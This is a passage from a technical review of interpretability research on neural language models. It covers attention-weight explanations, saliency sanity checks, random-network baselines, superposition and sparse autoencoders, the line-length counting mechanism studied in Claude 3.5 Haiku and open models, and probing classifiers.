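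For the second test, they kept the rest of the network fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and then searched for weights α̃ as different as possible from the originals that left the output y almost unchanged. In essence:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |y(α̃) − y(α)| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of weights ranges from 0, when they are identical, to about 0.69. The search often came close to that maximum. In one review containing "what a waste of time", the original weights highlighted "waste", and the alternative ones highlighted "was". With either set, the network gave the review a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. For hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because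 a few words determine the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. A trained part of the network computes the weights from the text. Jain and Wallace had bypassed it and chosen new weights for each review separately, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce those weights. Many combinations of weights will also give the same result, because an average IMDB review has 179 weights and the prediction is a single number. A prediction can also have more than one valid explanation.

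Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On the two news tasks, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942), so it is no surprise that changing the weights has little effect there. On the diabetes task, equal weights reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.706. However, when they retrained the same network from eight random starting points, its weights for patients without diabetes varied considerably with only the starting point changed.

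Next they trained a complete second network to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible, so the weights could no longer be picked separately for each review. On four tasks they found networks that matched the original's F1, with average divergences in attention between 0.41 and 0.51. For a given change in the output, attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's results, but the main finding still held that networks can make much the same predictions with quite different attention.

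Their last test asked whether the original weights contained anything useful. They trained a simpler classifier that sees each word in isolation, and imposed weights on it from various sources. The table gives its F1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
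| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second network, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain some information about which words matter for the task. The second network's weights mostly gave much worse results, and on film reviews they did worse than equal weights. The diabetes comparison is not quite fair, because the second network's own F1 had fallen to 0.690 at this setting.

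Jain and Wallace's narrower claim, that an attention map does not identify the one set of words responsible for a prediction, still holds. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that Jain and Wallace's results should worry anyone who uses attention maps to find such a set. The broader claim, that attention weights offer no meaningful explanation, does not hold as stated. Still, a second classifier's ability to use the weights doesn't show that they reflect how the first classifier reached its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model did. They think attention can provide a plausible explanation even when it doesn't provide a faithful one.

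In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of parts of the input, but that rankings based on gradients predicted it better in many cases.

All of these experiments used fairly simple classifiers. In a transformer, the vector at each position mixes in information from other words after the first layer, so reading a bright square as a link between two words is at least as risky there.

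### Saliency maps

Some researchers asked why anyone needed attention weights for this job when saliency methods already existed. A saliency map scores each part of the input by its effect on the prediction. One common version multiplies the input by the gradient:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

S is the network's score for a class, such as "positive", and ⊙ means that each input number is multiplied by its own gradient. Suppose S = 4x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ and the input is (0, 0, 3, 2). The gradient is (4, −1, 2, −1), so the map is (0, 0, 6, −2). The third input raised the score by 6 and the fourth lowered it by 2. The first has the largest gradient, but its entry in the map is zero because its value is zero. In text, each word is represented by a vector, so researchers can add up the products across its vector to get one score per word.

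Replacing the network's weights with arbitrary ones changes the gradient to (−2, 3, −1, 2) and the map to (0, 0, −3, 4). The signs have flipped, but if the picture shows only the size of each score, the third and fourth inputs still stand out. The input alone determines this, because the first two values are zero and so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found this problem in real image classifiers. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 steps, block by block from the output down, redrawing the saliency maps after each step. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal.

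Maps of the plain gradient changed when the weights were randomised, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Gradient-times-input fell between the two. Its scores soon lost any correlation with the originals when signs were included, but stayed similar when signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised.

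In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so networks could learn them only by memorising. The trained networks reached over 95% accuracy on these false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each image. A viewer would probably have taken the highlighting as a sensible explanation of how a working network read the digit.

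Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a trained network. People recognise the object from its edges and assume that the network did too.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort this test. If an image contains only one object, a good map and a bad map may both highlight it. The paper therefore uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. This result casts doubt on the verdict against guided backpropagation, but the paper accepts that a map should depend on the model it explains.

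These results are about images. Text has no edges or black background, and the numbers in a word's vector are rarely zero, so gradient-times-input may behave differently on text. This is easy to check by running the test on a language model.

### Checks that would catch these errors

The simplest precaution is to choose examples at random. *ICA Lens* (2026) does this for directions in language models found by independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals. Annotators examined 50 randomly chosen components from each of three models and could label 142 of the 150, 127 of them with high confidence. Random selection avoids hand-picking, but a high success rate alone is weak evidence, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for 82% of random directions. Researchers need to run the same procedure on random directions and random sentences for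 comparison. Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly advised using several datasets, and for unit 221 a second one was enough to expose the problem.

Researchers now ask more generally for results to be compared with those from a randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for those that would pass by chance. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the network's activations correlated "significantly" with sentiment, although it had learned nothing. A standard correction for multiple tests removes this error, but others survive the correction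 and can only be found by comparison with a random network.

The paper points out that such comparisons take little computation. They usually need no retraining, and 20 randomised versions are enough to reach the conventional 5% significance level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. The paper exempts exploratory work meant only to suggest hypotheses, which includes much visualisation.

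Some researchers now run these comparisons. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' weight test to a new image model as a routine step. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) sets out null models for analysing the individual attention units of twelve pretrained language models. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, to detect the effects of further training on a model. The detection still worked when the researchers replaced the dictionary with random directions, so they kept the detector but dropped the claim that it revealed anything about the learned features.

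It also helps to write down a prediction before looking at the picture. Someone who thinks unit 221 detects questions about songs could predict that such questions, taken from a new source, will activate it more than Wikipedia sentences about battles. If they don't, the idea is wrong, and the written prediction prevents anyone from reinterpreting the picture to save it. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), which tests whether a language model can audit small medical prediction networks, comes close to this practice. The researchers recorded the plan, test materials and scoring code for each experiment before its first run. They disclosed that the record was internal and that they designed some later experiments after seeing earlier results.

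These individual papers don't show how common the checks are. The checks are probably not yet routine, since *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) was still calling on researchers to develop shared guidelines in June 2026. Automation may also bring back the old problem in a new form. Researchers now often have a language model write the description of a unit and score it automatically, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that shortcuts in the scoring data can inflate the results.

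## Are single units the right thing to look at?

BERT's unit 221 seemed to mean different things in different datasets. Units also often respond to several unrelated things within a single dataset, and researchers call such units polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language model internals, describes them as widespread.

One reason may be that nothing ties a property to a unit. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. No step in the network treats the numbers in that vector one at a time. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would change every unit's activations but not the network's predictions. A property can therefore lie along any direction, and there is no particular reason for it to line up with a unit. Inside a layer, however,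 a non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, acts on each unit separately. Single units are more likely to be meaningful there, but many are still polysemantic.

### Three features in two dimensions

A network may also have more properties to store than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) explores the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer with d units represents many more than d features by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

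Suppose a layer has two units and has to record three things about a sentence: whether it mentions a song, a date or a bracket. Three directions at 120° to each other will do:

song = (0.87, 0.5), date = (−0.87, 0.5), bracket = (0, −1)

The representation h is the sum of the directions for whatever the sentence contains. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies h by that feature's direction, number by number, adds up the results and applies ReLU:

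| Sentence contains | h | Song, date, bracket before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Song and date | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer recovers a single feature perfectly and two together at half strength, but three cancel out. Superposition therefore helps only when features are rare. If each feature occurs in 5% of sentences, independently of the others, two or more occur together in 0.7% of sentences, and the layer makes errors only on those. If it instead used one unit for the song and one for the date and ignored brackets, it would make errors on 5% of sentences. When each feature occurs in half of all sentences, both schemes fail on 50% of sentences, so superposition has no advantage.

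The second unit has an activation of 0.5 for a song and 0.5 for a date. Someone listing the sentences that activate it most would find songs and dates mixed together and might dismiss the network as uninterpretable, even though each feature has its own clean direction.

A real layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold many more than 4,096 features with little interference between any two, because the dot product of two random unit vectors in that space is typically about 0.016 in absolute value, compared with 0.5 in this example.

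Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units don't prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that such units can arise even when a network has enough units for all its features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions that overlap, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. Most use a sparse autoencoder. They run the language model over a large amount of text, save the activations h from one place in the network, and train a second, much simpler network to reconstruct them:

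z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each item in the dictionary. Most of these numbers should be zero. Each column of W_out is a direction, and the second line, the decoder, adds these directions up in the amounts given by z. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 items for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the number of units.

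Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over all the saved activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. With so many items to choose from, the autoencoder could reconstruct its input well in many uninformative ways, so the second term penalises using many items at once. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Penalising the number of non-zero entries in z would be more natural, but that number doesn't respond to small changes in the weights, so it would provide no useful gradient for training.

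The autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving every z_i and doubling the length of every direction, without making z any sparser, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of features that are present. If one feature of strength a would reconstruct h perfectly, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. Some newer versions avoid this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

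### Who describes 70,000 features?

Researchers work out what a feature stands for by listing the passages that activate it most, which can mislead them just as it can with single units. A whole dictionary has too many features to describe by hand, so they have a language model write the descriptions.

Using a language model to describe units goes back to Bills and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave a model one unit's activations on a set of passages and had it write a description. A model then predicted the unit's activations from the description alone, and they scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real values. This takes a lot of computation, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe two tests that need less and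 have since become common. In detection, a model is given the description and picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. For a feature described as "names of rivers", a mark on "Danube" would be right and one on "flooded" would be wrong.

These tests give a score between 0.5, for guessing, and 1, for a description that perfectly separates examples where the feature is active from examples where it isn't. A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but the network may still not use it.

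### Would a random network do as well?

Heap and colleagues ran the check that Adebayo and colleagues had run on saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word's vector. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder and take the fuzzing test.

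For the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. But among the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap.

A random network has learned nothing, but the same word still produces similar activations in it each time. A feature that responds only to "the" is easy to describe and score. Heap and colleagues checked for such features by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained networks, this spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few words, a difference the standard score had missed.

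They also showed in a toy case that a random network can preserve superposition from its input. They compressed three rarely active features into two dimensions, where a plot of the data showed distinct arms, and ran the result through a small random network. The arms were still visible in the output, with fewer points between them than before.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they froze the dictionary's directions at random values, in another they froze the encoder, and in a third they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. They compared these with fully trained autoencoders:

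| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a property from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because none of these versions was fully random and each could still train everything outside the restricted part. In the version with limited movement, a direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction the network might use. Still, anyone who took 0.87 as proof of meaningful features would have been wrong about a severely restricted autoencoder.

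Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations, which they generated in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much rarer than others. Three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all from among the most frequent. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction error didn't reveal how many features they had missed. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them, so the failure isn't inevitable.

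A more practical objection is that simpler tools may work as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes built on sparse autoencoder features with simple probes, and found no consistent gain from the features. This result matters more to people who already have labelled examples of the property they are looking for than to people who don't yet know what to look for, which is the situation sparse autoencoders are meant for.

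### What the method's users reply

Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores can't show that sparse autoencoders succeed on trained networks. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, attribute some of the bad results to reading features one at a time. They found that Llama 3.1 8B represents many quantities, such as temperature, age and the day of the week, along curves or surfaces, which the field calls manifolds. An autoencoder can cover a curve with several features, each active on one stretch of it.

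This would explain several complaints. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations may divide the same curve into different features and so appear to disagree. Turning up one feature pushes the activations off the curve, which may be why such interventions often work badly. Describing one feature also gives little information about the curve as a whole.

The explanation is good, but it only partly defends the method. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders often cover a curve badly, with redundant features in some places and features that respond to more than one thing. They developed a way to identify features that belong together by how often they are active at the same time, but acknowledged that features with mixed responses make it unreliable.

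The other reply is to use the method to find something people had missed. The most detailed example is about an old subject, the length of a line of text.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

Karpathy and colleagues' LSTM had a single cell whose value fell steadily over each line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, tracks its position in a line. They stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped each text to a fixed maximum width of between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

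Predicting line breaks is harder than it looks because the model receives tokens with no indication of how many characters each contains. It must calculate the current line's length, infer the maximum width from the lines above, and determine whether the next word will fit. In the most frequently used example, the width is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the right prediction is a line break.

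Gurnee and colleagues began with a dictionary of ten million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Two features were active on the last word of the example. One responded when the line was about 35 to 55 characters long, and the other at about 45 to 65. They then averaged every feature's activation at each line length and found ten features that together covered lengths up to 150 characters. Features for longer lines covered wider ranges, and at most lengths two features were active at once.

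They then averaged the activations themselves at each length from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In those six dimensions, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three. The ten features lay along the curve, and combinations of neighbouring features reproduced all of it closely.

A linear probe could predict the count almost perfectly from the activations after an early layer, with an R² of 0.985, meaning that its predictions accounted for 98.5% of the variance. However, the model stores the count along a curve that bends through several dimensions, not along a straight line like the value of the LSTM's cell. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable values would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbours. The curve keeps neighbours apart while all the activations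 stay about the same size.

A curve also makes two lengths easier to compare. In a transformer, each attention head (a unit of attention with its own weights) computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each earlier position. It attends most to positions whose keys match the query. Haiku stores the width of a line at the line break that ends it, on a separate curve. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate the two curves so that a count of i aligns with a width slightly larger than i.

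A circle shows the principle. Put a count i at angle θi and a width k at angle θk, and let the head rotate the count by a further θε. The match between query and key is then

cos(θ(k − i − ε))

which is greatest when k − i = ε, meaning that ε characters are left. The same rotation works for any width, provided that the angles don't go all the way round. With single numbers instead of points on a curve, the head could only multiply i by k, and the result would keep growing as the line got longer, without a peak near the end.

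One attention head is not enough to distinguish how many characters are left. The output of one head was much the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values that matter.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked places with a line break above places without one 91% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

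### Testing the account

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the count curve by removing the curve's main directions from the activations in one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

A finer test changed the count without removing it. They took the average activations for the true count, 42, out of the example and put in the average for another count c:

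a_new = a − μ_42 + μ_c

They did this at the last word in three early layers, with a matching change at the word before. The probability of a line break changed as c varied, and changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to produce this effect. This is far stronger evidence than a coloured passage of text, though they report the test for only one prompt. They ran the same two kinds of test on the directions that represent the number of characters left, with similar results.

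They also used the account to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, where it means nothing, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most only moderately changed the probability of a line break, which started at 0.79. The few that changed it a lot mostly came from code and tended to draw the heads' attention away from the line break.

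The dictionary's features helped Gurnee and colleagues work out what to look for. They had first tried using only probes and interventions, and made no progress. They had not thought to separate the length of the current line from the maximum width, did not expect the width to be stored only at line breaks, and had trained probes that assumed a straight-line representation. But the features' roles were not clear from their top examples, and dozens seemed to be vaguely about line breaks. The researchers could tell them apart only after measuring them on text with known line lengths. This is one team's experience, without a comparison team, and the method took a great deal of their time.

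### Does the same thing happen in open models?

Outsiders cannot examine Haiku's activations, so independent checks have to use other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers several families, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the share of line breaks each model predicted, the best linear probe for the count, and how much of the variance in the average activations three components captured:

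| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² (layer) | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 (11) | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 (5) | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 (6) | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 (3) | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 0.363 (6) | 78.8% |

The better models show a similar helix, and in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, features from existing sparse autoencoders each cover a part of it. Unlike in Haiku, the signal never peaked in the first two layers, and three dimensions held most of it instead of six. Larger models did not always do better. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of the breaks and the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, probably because of what was in their training text. The automatic descriptions of the features often sounded plausible but missed their role in tracking position.

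T-Tech made no interventions, and the shape of the curve is weak evidence by itself. Principal component analysis tends to turn any data that change smoothly in order into waves with a period close to the length of the range. The helices in the three best-fitting models have periods of about 155, close to the line length of 150 characters. Even GPT-2, which can hardly do the task, produced a rough helix. The two Pythia models give another reason for caution, because the count is slightly easier to decode from the one that predicts far fewer line breaks.

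Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the missing intervention on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found the helix in layer 5, where a linear probe reached an R² of 0.86. Removing the helix's three dimensions sharply increased the distance between the predicted and correct line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. So this model uses the part of its activations that contains the helix.

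They then tested whether a neater helix would make the model better at breaking lines. They trained a small set of extra weights to move the activations closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the neater helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying other directions, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement. Training on the helix had evidently changed something else that mattered, so the helix is at most part of the explanation for how well the model breaks lines.

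A similar mechanism appears in other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given number of words. Three attention heads in one layer responded increasingly strongly as the end approached. In a related test, the model read two random strings of the same length and had to predict where a third would end. When they replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model ended the third at close to the shorter length. The heads matched position to length along two aligned curves, as in Haiku. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, so this extends the result to another model but is not a fully independent check.

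Other ordered quantities fit the pattern less well. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found a simple curve tiled by features only where the model could work out the quantity from the current token. Indentation and table rows, which depend on several positions, mostly took up more dimensions. The size of numbers formed no clean shape, although a linear probe could still decode it. For indentation, the rotation was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models. One probe for bracket depth reached 99% on its training examples but only 53% to 57% on new ones.

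## How does a probing classifier work?

Several of the line-break studies used linear probes to show that a model's activations contain a count of characters. Probing is older than those studies and simpler than training a sparse autoencoder. If a probe does well on new sentences, the property it predicts can be decoded from the activations, though the model may not use that property.

### The parts and the procedure

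Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the method a notation. The original model f turns an input x into an output ŷ, and f_l(x) is the representation of x at layer l. The probe g turns that representation into ẑ, a prediction of the property z. The model and the probe learn from different datasets:

f: x → ŷ, trained on D_O = {(x, y)}

g: f_l(x) → ẑ, trained on D_P = {(x, z)}

For example, f might label reviews as positive or negative while g predicts each word's part of speech. If f is a language model, y is the next or missing word. D_P needs labels for z, which can come from people or a program such as an automatic parser.

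The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the weights of f, so that training the probe cannot change the model.
2. Run f over the texts in D_P and record f_l(x) for each word or sentence.
3. Train g to predict z from most of the recorded vectors.
4. Measure g's accuracy on vectors from the remaining texts.
5. Repeat with other layers or other models, keeping the probe and the data the same, and compare the scores.

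The bracket-depth probe that failed on new examples shows why the fourth step matters. A score of, say, 87.8% means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the score from always guessing the most common label, from simpler word vectors or from an untrained network. Some also estimate an upper limit, for instance from how well people do the task. The score depends on g and D_P as well as on f, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the model.

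### A small example

The most common probe is logistic regression. For a property with two values, it calculates

P(z = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h = f_l(x), w is a list of weights with one for each hidden unit, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1, as it does in an LSTM's gates.

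Suppose that a layer has three hidden units and z = 1 means that the subject is plural. All the numbers in this example are invented. At the end of "The keys to the cabinet" the activations are (1.2, 0.3, −0.4), and at the end of "The key to the cabinets" they are (−0.9, 0.5, 0.6). Partway through training, the probe has w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5. For the first phrase,

w·h + b = 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.4, and σ(1.4) = 0.80

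so the probe gives "plural" a probability of 80%. For the second phrase the total is −2.5 and the probability is 8%. Both predictions are right.

Training nudges the weights after each example, or each batch of examples, by

w ← w + r (z − P) h

where r sets the size of the step, and b changes by r (z − P). With r = 0.5, one step on the first phrase raises its probability of "plural" from 0.80 to 0.84. The nudges get smaller as the predictions improve.

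These two phrases make a good test because each contains an attractor, so a probe that had learned to detect only the number of the latest noun would get both wrong. If D_P contained only phrases like "The keys" and "The key", the same probe would get everything right, and nobody could tell from its score that it was using the number of the latest noun rather than that of the subject.

Logistic regression separates the two classes with a flat boundary, so it works when the property varies along some direction in the representation. A probe with its own hidden layer can also separate classes that a flat boundary can't. Belinkov and Glass report that such probes usually score higher than logistic regression but tend to rank models and layers in the same order.

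### Translation networks and sentence vectors

The first studies of this kind, in 2015, trained classifiers on word vectors that stay the same in every sentence. A year later Shi, Padhi and Knight used the method on neural translation to find out what kinds of syntactic information a network learned without being given any, and how much. They trained one network to translate English into French and another to translate it into German. Then they ran the encoders, the parts that turn the English sentence into vectors, over text with grammatical labels, and trained logistic regression on the hidden activations.

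According to Belinkov and Glass, the encoders had learned a significant amount of syntax, about both single words and whole sentences. Lower layers kept more local detail and upper layers more global information. However, the probes had fairly little training data, and later researchers could not tell whether Shi and colleagues had used different verbs in the training and test sentences. If "said" appears in both, a probe can predict the past tense by recognising the word.

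In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether a vector representing a whole sentence reveals more basic properties, namely the sentence's length, the words it contains and their order. They compared the average of the sentence's word vectors, which ignores word order, with a vector from an LSTM trained to compress a sentence into one vector and then reproduce the sentence. They trained probes with one hidden layer on 150,000 Wikipedia sentences. The LSTM had also been trained on these sentences, so its scores represent a best case.

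To predict sentence length, the probe chose among eight ranges, and always guessing the most common one would have been 20% accurate. Accuracy was 82% to 87% with the LSTM's vectors, once they had enough dimensions, and 45% to 65% with the averaged word vectors. The result for the averages surprised Adi and colleagues, because dividing by the number of words ought to remove information about length. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one, so the probe was not relying on words typical of long sentences. It was mostly using the vector's magnitude. If the numbers in word vectors vary randomly around zero, the magnitude of an average of n vectors is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so the average for a 20-word sentence has about half the magnitude of the average for a 5-word one.

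In the order test, the probe received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words, and predicted which word came first. Its accuracy was 91% with the LSTM's vectors and 70% with the averages. The averages contain no information about order, but the probe could still do better than chance because some words usually come before others in English. When Adi and colleagues gave the probe the two word vectors without the sentence vector, its accuracy fell by only about three points. When they shuffled the words of each sentence, accuracy fell to chance with the averages but barely changed with the LSTM's vectors.

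Both surprising results were artefacts in a sense, but only the second arose because the labels could be predicted without the representation. A probe really can decode a sentence's length from the average of its word vectors, though for a reason unrelated to language.

### Ten tasks and an untrained network

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, extended this to ten tasks, each with 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences from books. They made each label equally common and, for tense and number, ensured that no target verb or noun appeared in both the training and test sentences. They tested three network designs, each trained in seven ways and also untrained, with random weights.

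The table covers one design, a pair of LSTMs that run over the sentence in opposite directions. It keeps each hidden unit's highest activation across the sentence. The scores are percentages:

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Averaged word vectors | Untrained network | Trained to translate into French | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
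| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
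| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Whether one word is an intruder | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Whether two clauses have changed places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

An automatic parser supplied the labels for tense, number and sentence structure, and the "ceiling" for those tasks is the share of 200 sampled sentences that the parser labelled correctly. Some scores exceed this ceiling because a probe can learn to repeat the parser's mistakes.

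On tense, the network trained to translate scores 89.5%, the untrained network 89.2% and the plain average 89.1%. Without the last two scores, a reader would probably conclude that learning to translate had taught the network about tense. Training for translation added about ten points at most on any task, and it lowered the score for identifying words by 30 points.

The untrained network does well partly because its input word vectors, which another program learned from text, already reflect tense and number. English is also repetitive. In 95% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, and in 76% the subject has the same number as most of the nouns. The network's random recurrent weights then add some information about word position.

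None of this explains why the untrained network scored 73% on the intruder task. In this task, the researchers replaced one word with another that was about as common next to the same neighbours, for example changing "a ploy" to "a spoonful". Word identity and position should not help much here. The network labelled 83% of the sentences as modified, while people judged 62% of them to be unmodified. The researchers found no pattern in its errors, so the score is weak evidence that it can detect which word makes no sense.

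Low scores can mislead too. A network trained to reproduce its input scored only 17.5% on identifying words, though it could hardly reproduce a sentence without information about the words in it. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the network stores this information in a form their probe could not easily extract. Adi and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility when they wrote that a failed probe means a property is absent, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".

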